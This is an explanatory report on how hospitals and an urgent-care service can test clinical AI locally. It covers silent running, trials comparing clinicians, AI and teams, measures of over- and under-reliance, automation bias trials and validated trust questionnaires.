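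Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. It outperformed the first version in all four, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. But the score at which it caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 in one health system to 37 in another. If the health system with the threshold of 14 had used 37 instead, it would have caught less than 60% of its cases. At the thresholds that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

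#### Choosing cases

Local testing starts with a sample of past cases. Consecutive cases are best for estimating an error rate because they aren't hand-picked. *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models*, for example, reports a study that enrolled every eligible patient admitted to an emergency intensive care unit in Shenzhen over 12 months.

Dangerous cases are rare, so a sample of consecutive consultations will contain few of them. If one in 500 urgent-care patients has a heart problem that needs attention that day, 1,000 consecutive consultations will include about two such patients. The service therefore also needs cases chosen because something may have gone wrong. *Screening for Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis in the ED Using eTriggers* looked at emergency patients who returned within 72 hours and were admitted, and at patients whom staff moved from a ward to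 intensive care. Physicians found a missed opportunity for diagnosis in 11% of the first group and 19% of the second, and each review took about five minutes. The urgent-care service could similarly select patients who went to an emergency department within a week of their consultation.

A sample with a disproportionate number of dangerous cases will exaggerate the overall error rate unless the service corrects for this. Suppose patients with chest or upper abdominal pain make up 10% of consultations, and the service tests the AI on 200 of these consultations and 200 others. The AI makes a serious error in 8 of the first group (4%) and 2 of the second (1%). The raw error rate is 10 in 400, or 2.5%. The expected rate in practice is 0.1 × 4% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.3%, or 13 patients a day.

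#### Setting the correct answer

For each case, someone has to decide what the AI should have said. In Shenzhen, three specialists set the diagnosis without seeing the AI's output, so a plausible answer couldn't influence them. Later test results and hospital visits can help establish the diagnosis, but the plan should be judged only on what was known at the time. Sending the woman with the burning pain for a heart tracing would still have been right if the tracing had turned out normal.

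The percentage of cases on which reviewers agree can be misleading. Two reviewers who each pass 90% of drafts at random will agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In the emergency department study, reviewers agreed on 81.9% of cases, and Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, was 0.77, which looks good. But if each reviewer flagged about 13% of cases, Cohen's kappa would be only about 0.2. A service should therefore also report how often its reviewers agreed that an error was present.

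Specific questions help reviewers agree. In the AI co-clinician study, pairs of actors ranked the systems and physicians very similarly on the total checklist score, with a correlation of 0.92. On whether the doctor had addressed the patient's concerns, the correlation was −0.06, which means there was no agreement. If reviewers can't agree on what counts as a serious error, the service should fix its definition before testing the AI.

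#### Results by patient group

The service should report results for each patient group separately, with the number of serious cases and a confidence interval. Wong and colleagues compared the sepsis model's AUC by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found no major differences beyond those associated with how common sepsis was in each group. This is reassuring, but a single hospital would struggle to show the same. One of the four health systems had only 30 Asian patients with sepsis among 103,818 encounters. If the model detected 18 of them, its sensitivity would be 60%, with a confidence interval from 41% to 77%. When a group has so few cases, the service can add past cases from that group or pool results with other providers. In urgent care, the groups should include older people and people who type in a second language, since the AI depends on how patients describe their symptoms.

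Testing the AI on more past records won't show how patients would have answered questions the clinician didn't ask. If the AI would have asked a patient about climbing stairs and the clinician didn't, the record contains no answer.

### Silent running

In silent running, the AI processes live cases, but nobody giving care sees its output. *Artificial intelligence in context* (2025) describes it as a way to test local performance, choose risk thresholds and see whether the system fits into the hospital's operations. Practice varies, and Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* says there are no formal guidelines for silent running.

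In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe an LLM system that reads cancer patients' notes to find side effects of immunotherapy, such as inflammation of the lungs or heart. They ran it silently on 884 notes from May to July 2025. They used the F1 score, which falls with missed events and false alarms and equals 1 if there are neither. The system had scored 0.92 to 0.93 for current side effects on past notes but scored only 0.72 on live notes. The researchers attribute the drop to changes in how clinicians wrote notes and in the mix of patients. The system matched human reviewers on severity in only 62% of notes.

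Silent running can also reveal faults that a hospital can fix. *The silent trial* describes a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants. Its AUC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50, no better than chance, when it was run silently. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had all changed. After they corrected for these changes, the AUC rose to between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent runs.

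Live data are also useful for checking thresholds. At the University of California San Diego, Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, tested a sepsis predictor on 754 emergency visits over six weeks. A risk score above 0.75 triggered an alarm. For scores between 0.5 and 0.75, an LLM first searched the notes for signs of sepsis or of conditions that resemble it. This raised the share of alarms that were correct from 25% to 58%, and the system still caught 71% of cases. Two clinicians then read the records of 50 patients with false alarms and agreed that 31 had a suspected bacterial infection when the alarm went off, so many of the false alarms would have been worth a doctor's attention.

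How long the AI should run silently depends on how common the outcome is and how long it takes to appear. With two serious heart cases a day, the urgent-care service would collect about 120 in 60 days, then need perhaps another month to learn what happened to those patients. If the AI's drafts gave the right urgency in 114 of the 120, the rate would be 95%, with a confidence interval from about 89% to 98%. The service must also decide beforehand what to do if the hidden AI flags a patient whom a clinician has just reassured. The service could have a doctor outside the care team check the most urgent disagreements the same day, and record each time that doctor intervenes.

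An AI that takes the history can't run completely silently, because the patient has to answer its questions. The service can instead have clinicians take the histories while the AI drafts summaries and plans from their conversations. This tests the drafts but not the AI's questions, which will have been tested only on simulated patients before the first supervised use.

Hiding the AI's output from clinicians makes its accuracy figures more reliable. Wong and colleagues point out that visible sepsis alerts can prompt doctors to order cultures and antibiotics. Their definition of sepsis depended on those orders, so an alert could make a patient more likely to be counted as having sepsis. They would have preferred to run both versions of the Epic model silently, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts.

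Silent running can't show how clinicians will react. It might reveal that the AI gave the wrong urgency for six heart patients, but not whether a tired reviewer would have noticed those errors or weakened the advice in some of the 114 correct drafts. Testing that requires showing the output to some clinicians. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes such a test at a group of Kenyan clinics, using an LLM that warned clinicians about possible errors. One group of clinicians saw the warnings, while the system only recorded the warnings it would have shown the other group.

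## Testing whether clinician and AI do better together

To find out what clinicians do with an AI's output, a service has to compare the clinician alone, the AI alone, and the two together on the same cases. If the team does better than the clinician alone, the AI has helped. Complementarity is a stricter standard, because the team must also do better than the AI alone.

The trial that made this comparison famous, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), used GPT-4, which is now an old model. In late 2023, 50 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases drawn from real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references, and the rest had only the references. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Scorers who didn't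 know who had written the answers gave the physicians with GPT-4 a median of 76% and the others 74%. GPT-4 alone got 92%.

That last figure shows that GPT-4 knew enough to be useful. It had better answers than the physicians, yet giving them access to it barely changed theirs, and nobody knows why. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the trial tested none of the proposed explanations, such as poor prompting or physicians dismissing correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. The review also notes that the confidence interval for the benefit, from −4 to 8 percentage points, rules out a large gain but not a modest one.

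Most studies still don't include an AI-alone arm. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, collected 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI, and only 171 of them included a figure for the AI alone. A hospital can use the other results to learn whether AI helped people, but can't tell from them whether people working with AI did better than the AI alone.

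### Designing the comparison

In a parallel design, such as Goh's, different clinicians work with and without the AI. This is simple, but clinicians vary so much that it takes many of them to detect a small difference. In a crossover design, each clinician works both with and without the AI, in random order, and is compared with herself. She may remember what the AI told her, though, a problem called carryover. If she sees the same case twice, the study needs a washout period, often several weeks, for her to forget it. A washout won't remove a general lesson, such as a new habit of asking about blood thinners.

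A study doesn't need a washout period if no participant sees the same case twice. Wu and colleagues used this design in a randomised part of their NOHARM study. Each of 101 physicians wrote plans for six cases: two with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. The researchers varied the order, so practice and fatigue affected all three conditions about equally.

The simplest design asks clinicians to answer, shows them the AI's answer and lets them revise. Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, tested this with nine primary care physicians and 200 written scenarios. The share of plans that followed published guidance rose from 50.5% to 70.0%. But reconsidering an answer can improve it even without an AI, and the study had no comparison group that reconsidered without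 one. The trial in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) controlled for this by having both groups reconsider their first diagnoses, one with the internet and the other with the internet plus an LLM.

Scorers should not know the source of each answer. Hiding it takes some work, because AI answers tend to be longer and revised answers may mention the AI. Bergamaschi and colleagues removed such mentions before an automated grader scored the plans.

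The urgent-care service could run its own comparison on 240 past consultations. For each one, one clinician would write a plan from the conversation alone and a second would review the AI's draft. Scorers would then judge both plans and the unreviewed draft. Suppose 12 of the 240 drafts contain a serious error, and the reviewers correct eight of these but introduce serious errors into four others. The number of bad plans falls from 12 to eight, but chance could explain the drop. If reviewers were just as likely to spoil a draft as to fix one, a split at least as uneven as eight to four would occur 39% of the time. With the same proportions, the service would need about 800 cases to make chance an unlikely explanation.

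### A system built for collaboration

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tried to fix the problem Goh's trial had exposed. They reused that trial's six cases and scoring, but instructed GPT-4 to work as a colleague. The clinician and the AI each analysed the case. The AI then produced a table showing which diagnoses came from the clinician, the AI or both, with a short critique of each, and the clinician could discuss it before answering.

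The trial randomised 70 physicians into two groups. One group of 27 saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other 43 answered first, using conventional resources, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers.

| | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| AI second, after the physician's own answer | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The paper's abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, which is the median of 89.5%, rounded. The physicians' figures are means, so the AI's mean of 87% is the right comparison, and it puts the AI two points ahead of the AI-first group instead of five. Both AI figures are imprecise because they come from 30 answers, five for each case. Everett and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the AI alone and the assisted physicians, but a sample this small can't show that they were equally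 good.

The 30 answers were a random sample of those the AI gave physicians in the AI-first group. Those physicians therefore started from analyses that scored about 87% and handed in answers that scored 85%. They did much better than physicians without AI, but there is no sign that they improved on the AI's analyses.

The trial had no separate group without AI, so the 75% is the average of the first answers from the AI-second group. The rise from 75% to 82% compares results before and after AI, so it includes any benefit of a second look. The comparison between 75% and 85% is between randomised groups.

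Everett and colleagues also scored the final diagnosis and next steps separately, since a clinician would act on these. In the AI-second group, this score rose in 52 of 146 cases after the physician saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12 (8%). Eleven of those 12 lost one point out of four, which could mean a slightly less specific diagnosis or a missing test that mattered a great deal.

The AI alone scored about as well as in Goh's trial, so Everett and colleagues attribute their physicians' larger gains to the collaborative design rather than a better model. That is plausible, but they did not randomise anyone to an ordinary chatbot, and their physicians had more experience with generative AI than Goh's did.

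### Which tasks favour the team

The broadest evidence, from medicine and other fields, comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. To combine results measured on different scales, it used Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. Teams did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the second effect disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues counted only studies from 2022 and 2023. The effect returned in their 2026 update, which covers generative AI and almost entirely new studies. There, *g* was 0.53 for teams compared with people alone and −0.35 for teams compared with the better of people or AI alone.

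In the 2024 analysis, human-AI teams did better than either partner alone when the human was the stronger one (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (*g* = −0.54). For example, people classifying birds got 81% right, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people got 55% right, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to overrule the AI.

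The clinical evidence follows the same pattern. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, analysed seven studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's and then decided. The team did better than both partners in three. In all three, the clinicians had been more accurate than the AI, if only slightly, and in the other four the AI had been more accurate. Two of the studies show how this happens:

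| | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 76% | 77% |
| AI alone | 80% | 73% |
| Together | 77% | 80% |
| Only the clinician was right: she kept her answer | 202 | 954 |
| Only the clinician was right: she switched to the AI's | 21 | 540 |
| Only the AI was right: she switched to the AI's answer | 46 | 827 |
| Only the AI was right: she kept her own | 238 | 251 |

When clinicians change their minds only where they disagree with the AI, the team does better than the AI if they rightly overrule it more often than they wrongly overrule it. The endoscopists did so by 954 to 251, while the radiologists fell short, by 202 to 238. (In a few cases clinicians changed an answer on which they and the AI had agreed, but this doesn't alter either result.)

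Campagner and colleagues' counts show that in all four studies where the team did worse than the AI, clinicians whose first answer was wrong kept it more often than they switched to the AI's correct one. This suggests a different problem from the "dominance trap" the paper describes, in which a strong AI makes clinicians less likely to correct it. The radiologists kept 202 of their 223 correct answers when the AI was wrong, but they were bad at accepting good advice. Three of the four studies, and possibly the fourth, used a simulated AI, so clinicians might respond differently to a system they know.

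Wu and colleagues found something similar with a current LLM. Physicians with access to GPT-5.4 wrote better plans than those without, but still scored below leading LLMs working alone. Many exchanged only a message or two with it and left appropriate recommendations out of their plans. If they had added everything GPT-5.4 recommended, they would have scored higher than either physicians or LLMs working alone. The physicians' plans and GPT-5.4's recommendations therefore each included useful items the other lacked, but the teams lost much of the benefit of combining them.

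Reviews that only compare clinicians with and without AI can't detect such losses, because they don't show how the AI would have performed alone. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, for example, pooled 23 studies and found a sensitivity of 66% without AI and 79% with it, though the overall improvement in accuracy was not statistically significant.

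Teams seem to do better on writing tasks. In the 2024 analysis, teams producing open-ended content did slightly better than the better partner working alone, though the gain could have been due to chance. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, physicians edited an LLM's explanations of end-of-life care for simulated intensive-care cases. Raters preferred the edited versions to those written by physicians or the LLM alone, on both empathy and medical validity. The urgent-care AI both chooses a diagnosis and writes to the patient, so a clinician's edits might improve the message without making the diagnosis more accurate.

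Less experienced clinicians usually gain the most from AI support. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, it raised the share of correct stroke treatment decisions from 60% to 85% among non-specialists, but expert specialists did not improve significantly. The urgent-care service should therefore report results separately for its nurse practitioners and its most experienced doctors.

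### Who goes first and who sees what

Everett's physicians scored about the same overall whether they saw the AI's answer before or after giving their own, but those who saw it first did 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps. Clinicians who see the AI's answer first may anchor on it, meaning that it pulls their own judgment towards it. The trial also found that the AI's answer was pulled towards the physician's. When the physician answered first, all three of her diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list 48% of the time. In the AI-first group, where the AI had not seen a physician's answer, its list fully matched a comparable physician's only 3% of the time. The check covered just 58 encounters and two of the cases, but the gap is large enough to take seriously.

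The AI was explicitly instructed to analyse the case before considering the physician's answer, but this didn't work because the answer was already in the text it was processing. A service that wants an independent second opinion should run the AI on the case first, store the result, and only then give it the clinician's answer. The clinician can still write her own answer before she sees the AI's.

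Having clinicians answer before seeing the AI's output doesn't guarantee their independence either. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested both orders on 82 difficult hormone cases. The AI alone diagnosed 57% correctly. Five junior specialists who answered first and then saw its output ended up with 48% to 56% correct, and were mostly right and wrong on the same cases as the AI. Six other physicians, who had the AI's output from the start, got 45% to 62% correct, and their results matched the AI's much less closely. The groups were small and made up of different people, so the results don't settle which order is better, but they are evidence against assuming that a clinician who answers first will stand by her answer.

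A conversation with an AI may help more than a one-way recommendation. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports that people who worked with an AI in dialogue improved even on questions the AI got wrong on its own, while people who only received its advice did not improve on those questions. The number of messages doesn't seem to matter, since physicians in Wu's study who exchanged more did no better.

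The display should make disagreements hard to overlook. For the woman with the burning pain, the clinician might record "possible heart problem, needs a tracing tonight" before opening the AI's draft. The screen would then show that assessment beside the AI's "reflux, see your doctor in two weeks" and the sentence about the stairs. It should also list any AI recommendations missing from the clinician's plan, so that the clinician has to reject them knowingly. Everett's table did some of this, but the AI failed to produce it in 10% of the AI-second cases, so ordinary software should build the comparison instead of the LLM. The trial tested the table only as part of the whole system, so its separate effect is unknown.

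### Do written cases understate clinicians?

Clinicians normally talk to patients and examine them. A written case contains findings that somebody has already collected and selected, and LLMs have been trained on a lot of text in this format. Goh and Everett both acknowledge this problem, which is a good reason for a hospital not to treat the AI's 87% as a prediction of how it would perform on the wards.

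The scoring can also favour the AI. Bergamaschi and colleagues note that physicians write short, prioritised plans, while graders check for every step on a list. More than half of the scenarios involved hospital or specialist care, which primary care physicians don't usually provide. Part of the 50.5% therefore reflects unfamiliar cases and brief notes rather than poor judgment. Bergamaschi and colleagues also cite a study in a working primary care clinic, where physicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective than the AI's.

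But the objection doesn't explain the AI's whole lead. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* describes research in which an LLM outperformed physicians on several tests, including one with real emergency department cases. The August 2026 trial by Nagda and colleagues tested the video version of Google's AMIE on actors. The AI had to ask its own questions and still gave the correct first diagnosis more often than physicians did. Nobody can press on a patient's abdomen through an app, so the objection is much weaker for the urgent-care service than for a hospital, although the service's clinicians could still telephone a patient and hear that she is short of breath.

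Written studies can also flatter the team. Everett's physicians spent more than ten minutes on each case, while the urgent-care service allows five.

### When the AI alone does as well

If the AI alone matches the team, review may still be worthwhile, but the service can no longer assume that review makes patients safer. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of serious errors and introduce one into 1% of sound drafts. If the AI makes serious errors in 5% of drafts, 1,000 consultations produce 50 bad drafts. Reviewers fix 30 and spoil about 10 sound ones, so about 30 bad plans reach patients instead of 50. If a new AI errs in only 1% of drafts, reviewers fix six of its 10 bad drafts and spoil about 10 sound ones, so about 14 bad plans reach patients instead of 10. When the AI's error rate is below about 1.6%, these reviewers introduce more serious errors than they fix, even if they are as careful as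 before.

The service could respond by making it harder to spoil a good draft, for instance by requiring a second opinion before anyone lowers the urgency. It could also give clinicians work that the AI can't do, such as calling the patient when the conversation leaves something out. In the 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this was an exploratory comparison between studies, not an experiment. Dividing the work this way at the urgent-care service would mean spending less of the clinician's five minutes rereading routine drafts and more on patients whose answers are vague or contradictory.

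Another option is to let the AI act alone, but an equal score on six written cases is not enough evidence for it. Everett's trial was far too small to measure rare serious errors, and its cases did not test whether the AI would have asked about the stairs. A service might also legitimately keep a clinician in charge because patients want someone who answers to them, but it should not then count her review as a safeguard until it has shown that she corrects more serious errors than she introduces.

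## Measuring clinicians' and patients' trust

Counting how often clinicians approve the AI's drafts is easy, but the result is hard to interpret. Suppose two clinicians each review 100 drafts, 10 of which contain a serious error, and each has an acceptance rate of 90%. One rejects exactly the 10 bad drafts. The other is tired and rejects 10 more or less at random, so he approves about nine of the bad ones. The rate will rise if the AI improves or if clinicians stop reading the drafts.

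Satisfaction scores have a similar weakness. A clinician may like the AI because it is accurate or because it saves her the effort of checking. The woman with the burning pain might give the service five stars for quickly reassuring her, then have a heart attack hours later. People can also report high trust in a system because it agrees with them, according to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026). The paper reviews 22 experiments that tried to measure reliance more carefully. Eight still reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often people changed their answers after seeing its advice, but neither figure shows whether the advice was right.

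### Three records for each case

To distinguish judgment from compliance, a service needs three records for each case: the clinician's first answer, the AI's advice and the clinician's final answer. It also needs to know the correct answer. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, use these records to calculate two ratios:

> **Relative AI reliance** = cases in which the clinician was wrong, the AI was right and she switched to its answer ÷ all cases in which the clinician was wrong and the AI was right
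>
> **Relative self-reliance** = cases in which the clinician was right, the AI was wrong and she kept her answer ÷ all cases in which the clinician was right and the AI was wrong

The under-reliance rate is 1 minus relative AI reliance, and the over-reliance rate is 1 minus relative self-reliance. Both ratios leave out cases where the AI's answer matched the clinician's first answer, because nobody can tell whether she followed the AI's judgment or her own.

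Suppose a clinician at the urgent-care service works through 200 past cases. The AI is right in 160 of them and her first answer is right in 130.

| Clinician's first answer | AI's advice | Cases | What she does | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 110 | Keeps her answer | 110 |
| Wrong | Right | 50 | Switches in 35 | 35 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | Keeps her answer in 12 | 12 |
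| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | Stays wrong | 0 |
| | | 200 | | 157 |

Relative AI reliance is 35/50, or 70%, so under-reliance is 30%. Relative self-reliance is 12/20, or 60%, so over-reliance is 40%. The team gets 78.5% of cases right, compared with 65% for the clinician alone and 80% for the AI alone. If the clinician always chose the better of the two answers, the team would get 180 cases right, or 90%.

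The AI has helped this clinician a great deal, but she would have done slightly better by copying it every time. She overruled it rightly in 12 cases and wrongly in 15, so the team got three fewer cases right than the AI alone.

Whether this counts as appropriate reliance depends on the definition. Schemmer and colleagues require complementarity, which she narrowly misses. She would have reached it by switching to the AI's answer in 39 of the 50 cases where only the AI was right, instead of 35. Raees and Papangelis use a looser definition, the ability to tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly. She shows some skill by that standard, because she switched in 70% of the cases where only the AI was right and 40% of those where only she was, while a clinician who switched at random would have about the same rate in both.

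The 90% is an upper limit that no clinician should expect to reach, because she has no way to notice some of the AI's errors. If she could notice none of them, her best policy would be to follow whichever was more accurate on average, her own judgment or the AI's. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore proposes a different benchmark, the best result achievable by combining the information in both answers.

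The example also assumes that answers do not change when the clinician and the AI are both right or both wrong. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that dermatologists' final answers differed in correctness from their first in only nine of 3,399 such cases. But the dermatologists were only judging whether a skin lesion was benign or malignant. A clinician who discusses an open-ended case with an LLM may reach a correct diagnosis that neither had proposed, so a service should count such cases rather than assume there are none.

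Any report of over-reliance should also give its formula. Ten of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used ratios like those above, but another ten counted as over-reliance every case in which both the AI and the final answer were wrong, even if the person had made the mistake before seeing the AI's advice. By that count, the clinician in the example over-relied in 28 of 40 cases (70%) and under-relied in 15 of 160 (9%). Depending on the formula, the same 200 cases can therefore make her look too reluctant to follow the AI or far too willing.

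### How clinicians respond to right and wrong advice

Küper and colleagues found severe under-reliance on AI advice among dermatologists. They asked 223 dermatologists to classify 24 images each, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was wrong about five of the images. The dermatologists switched to the correct answer in 10% of cases where only the AI was right, and kept their answer in 86% of cases where only they were right. Their accuracy rose by about one percentage point, to 65%, although copying the AI would have given them 79%.

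The scoring probably exaggerates the dermatologists' stubbornness. They answered on a scale from 0 to 100, and Küper and colleagues counted anything between 41 and 60 as wrong. A dermatologist who moved her rating of a malignant lesion from 30 to 58 after seeing the AI's advice had changed her mind considerably, but the study recorded no switch.

Radiologists in another experiment relied on the AI too much. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% and 20% correctly.

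This is the usual picture of automation bias, a term from aviation research. But a tendency to defer to machines can't explain the dermatologists' results. They had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, which may have made them less likely to change their minds. A hospital therefore can't apply an over-reliance rate from the literature to its own staff, especially since 20 of the 22 experiments Raees and Papangelis reviewed tested lay people or crowd workers.

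### The Qazi trials

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues have run two randomised trials on automation bias in physicians who use an LLM. The first, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Its 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

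Physicians given the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (confidence interval 8 to 20). For the leading diagnosis alone, it was 18 points. These gaps are averages over all six cases, so if performance on the three sound cases was unaffected, the loss on the three flawed ones was about twice as large. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

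Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial shows the effect of wrong information in general. A mistaken note from a colleague might have misled the physicians just as badly, in which case the result isn't specific to how people treat machines. The trial can't rule this out because no group received the same wrong advice from a human. It also had no group without advice, so the 14 points are the difference between the groups given good and bad advice, and part of that difference may come from the help that good advice gives.

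Another trial in Pakistan gives a rough idea of how large that part could be. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, AI-trained physicians scored 42.6% with conventional resources and 71.4% when they could also use an LLM. If the physicians with flawed advice in Qazi's trial matched the control group on the three sound cases, they would have averaged about 62% on the other three. That is far below the control group's 85% but well above the 43% that physicians in the other trial scored without an LLM. The comparison is loose, because the participants differed and the cases may have too, but it offers no evidence that the flawed advice was worse than no advice.

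Studies that recorded clinicians' unaided answers found that wrong advice from an AI can be worse than none. In Küper's study, dermatologists' accuracy on cases with wrong advice fell from 51% before they saw the advice to 44% afterwards. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment in which systematically biased predictions also pushed clinicians below their unaided accuracy, and explaining the predictions did not help significantly. Neither study compared wrong advice from an AI with wrong advice from a person.

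The objection is therefore valid as a point about the cause. It does not affect the over-reliance rate, which counts what clinicians did for whatever reason, and the patient is no better off if a colleague would have misled the clinician too. The cause does matter for choosing a remedy, because warning clinicians about machines will do little if they accept any plausible mistake. Showing the sentence about the stairs beside the diagnosis of reflux should help in either case.

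The second trial, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), tested a remedy. The researchers gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests, to set their expectations, and a rating for each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three LLMs of different families. The physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

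The researchers call this a behavioural nudge, but the traffic light also gave physicians what was in effect a second opinion from three other models. The improvement may have come more from that opinion than from closer checking, and the trial did not test the two cues separately. It matters which cue worked because the traffic light is reliable only if the models' ratings are. If the urgent-care service gave three LLMs only the AI's summary of the woman's history, which omits the stairs, all three might rate the reflux draft green, and the clinician would have even less reason to open the conversation. A service copying the idea should first measure how often the light is green on drafts with serious errors.

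### What questionnaires add

The three records show what a clinician did but not why. She may have checked the draft, run out of time or assumed that someone else had checked it. One GP in the interview study *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI* assumed that an AI tool would have gone through the right clinical governance, and said he would not double-check it because that would "do away with the value of it". A service's managers need to know this if their safety case depends on his review.

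Questionnaires can also show where clinicians hesitate to trust AI. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a survey of 57 acute-care clinicians, 75% said they would trust AI for stable ward patients but only 44% for critically ill ones. Such a gap is an early warning of under-reliance if a hospital's AI is equally accurate for both groups, but the caution is justified if the AI is less accurate for the sickest patients.

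Many organisations write their own question, such as "How much do you trust the AI?", but a validated questionnaire has passed several tests. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* (Kopka, Majeed and colleagues, 2026) describes how one such questionnaire was developed. The researchers used an LLM to write candidate statements about trust and distrust, then used software to remove redundant ones, which left 28. Ten experts judged whether each statement was relevant, and the researchers kept ten. Thirty lay people then checked that the remaining statements were clear.

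Finally, 385 people in the UK each read a description of a patient's symptoms and chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care. They saw advice from an AI, chose again and filled in the questionnaire. The researchers checked that the answers formed two groups, trust and distrust, as the theory predicted. They also tested whether the scores correlated with those from related questionnaires, but not strongly with those from unrelated ones, such as a measure of how smoothly a text reads. They compared the scores with how often people switched to the AI's choice when it differed from their own. The scale predicted switching better than general scales of trust in technology did. A four-item version gave nearly the same scores as the full one, with a correlation of 0.96.

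Some scales reach hospitals only partly validated. *Development of the perceived AI–physician consistency and trust scale for cardiology* describes a scale whose questions experts approved over three rounds, but nobody has yet confirmed that patients' answers fall into the scale's four proposed groups.

Questionnaire developers usually report internal consistency as Cronbach's alpha. A high alpha means that people who agree with one statement tend to agree with the others, but it does not show that the statements measure trust. Three rewordings of a question about whether a clinician likes the AI would have a high alpha without measuring whether she checks its drafts.

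Even a well-validated scale may predict intentions much better than actions. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) tested the 12-item Trust in Automation Scale, the most widely used questionnaire, on people who read short stories about AI products. For a medical diagnosis app, a model that included the trust score explained 88% of the variation in whether people said they would follow it. Among Küper's dermatologists, who had to act, trust explained 5.8% of the variation in how far they moved towards the AI's answer. The studies differ in many ways, but people who rate their trust and their intentions minutes apart probably try to be consistent, which could inflate the first figure. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a 2026 fact-checking experiment, self-reported reliance explained 18% of the variation in following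 the AI's advice.

Behaviour can also change while trust stays the same. Schemmer and colleagues asked 199 people to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI, and showed half of them which words had influenced its answer. This raised relative AI reliance from 30% to 39%, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Average trust was about 4.4 out of 7 in both groups.

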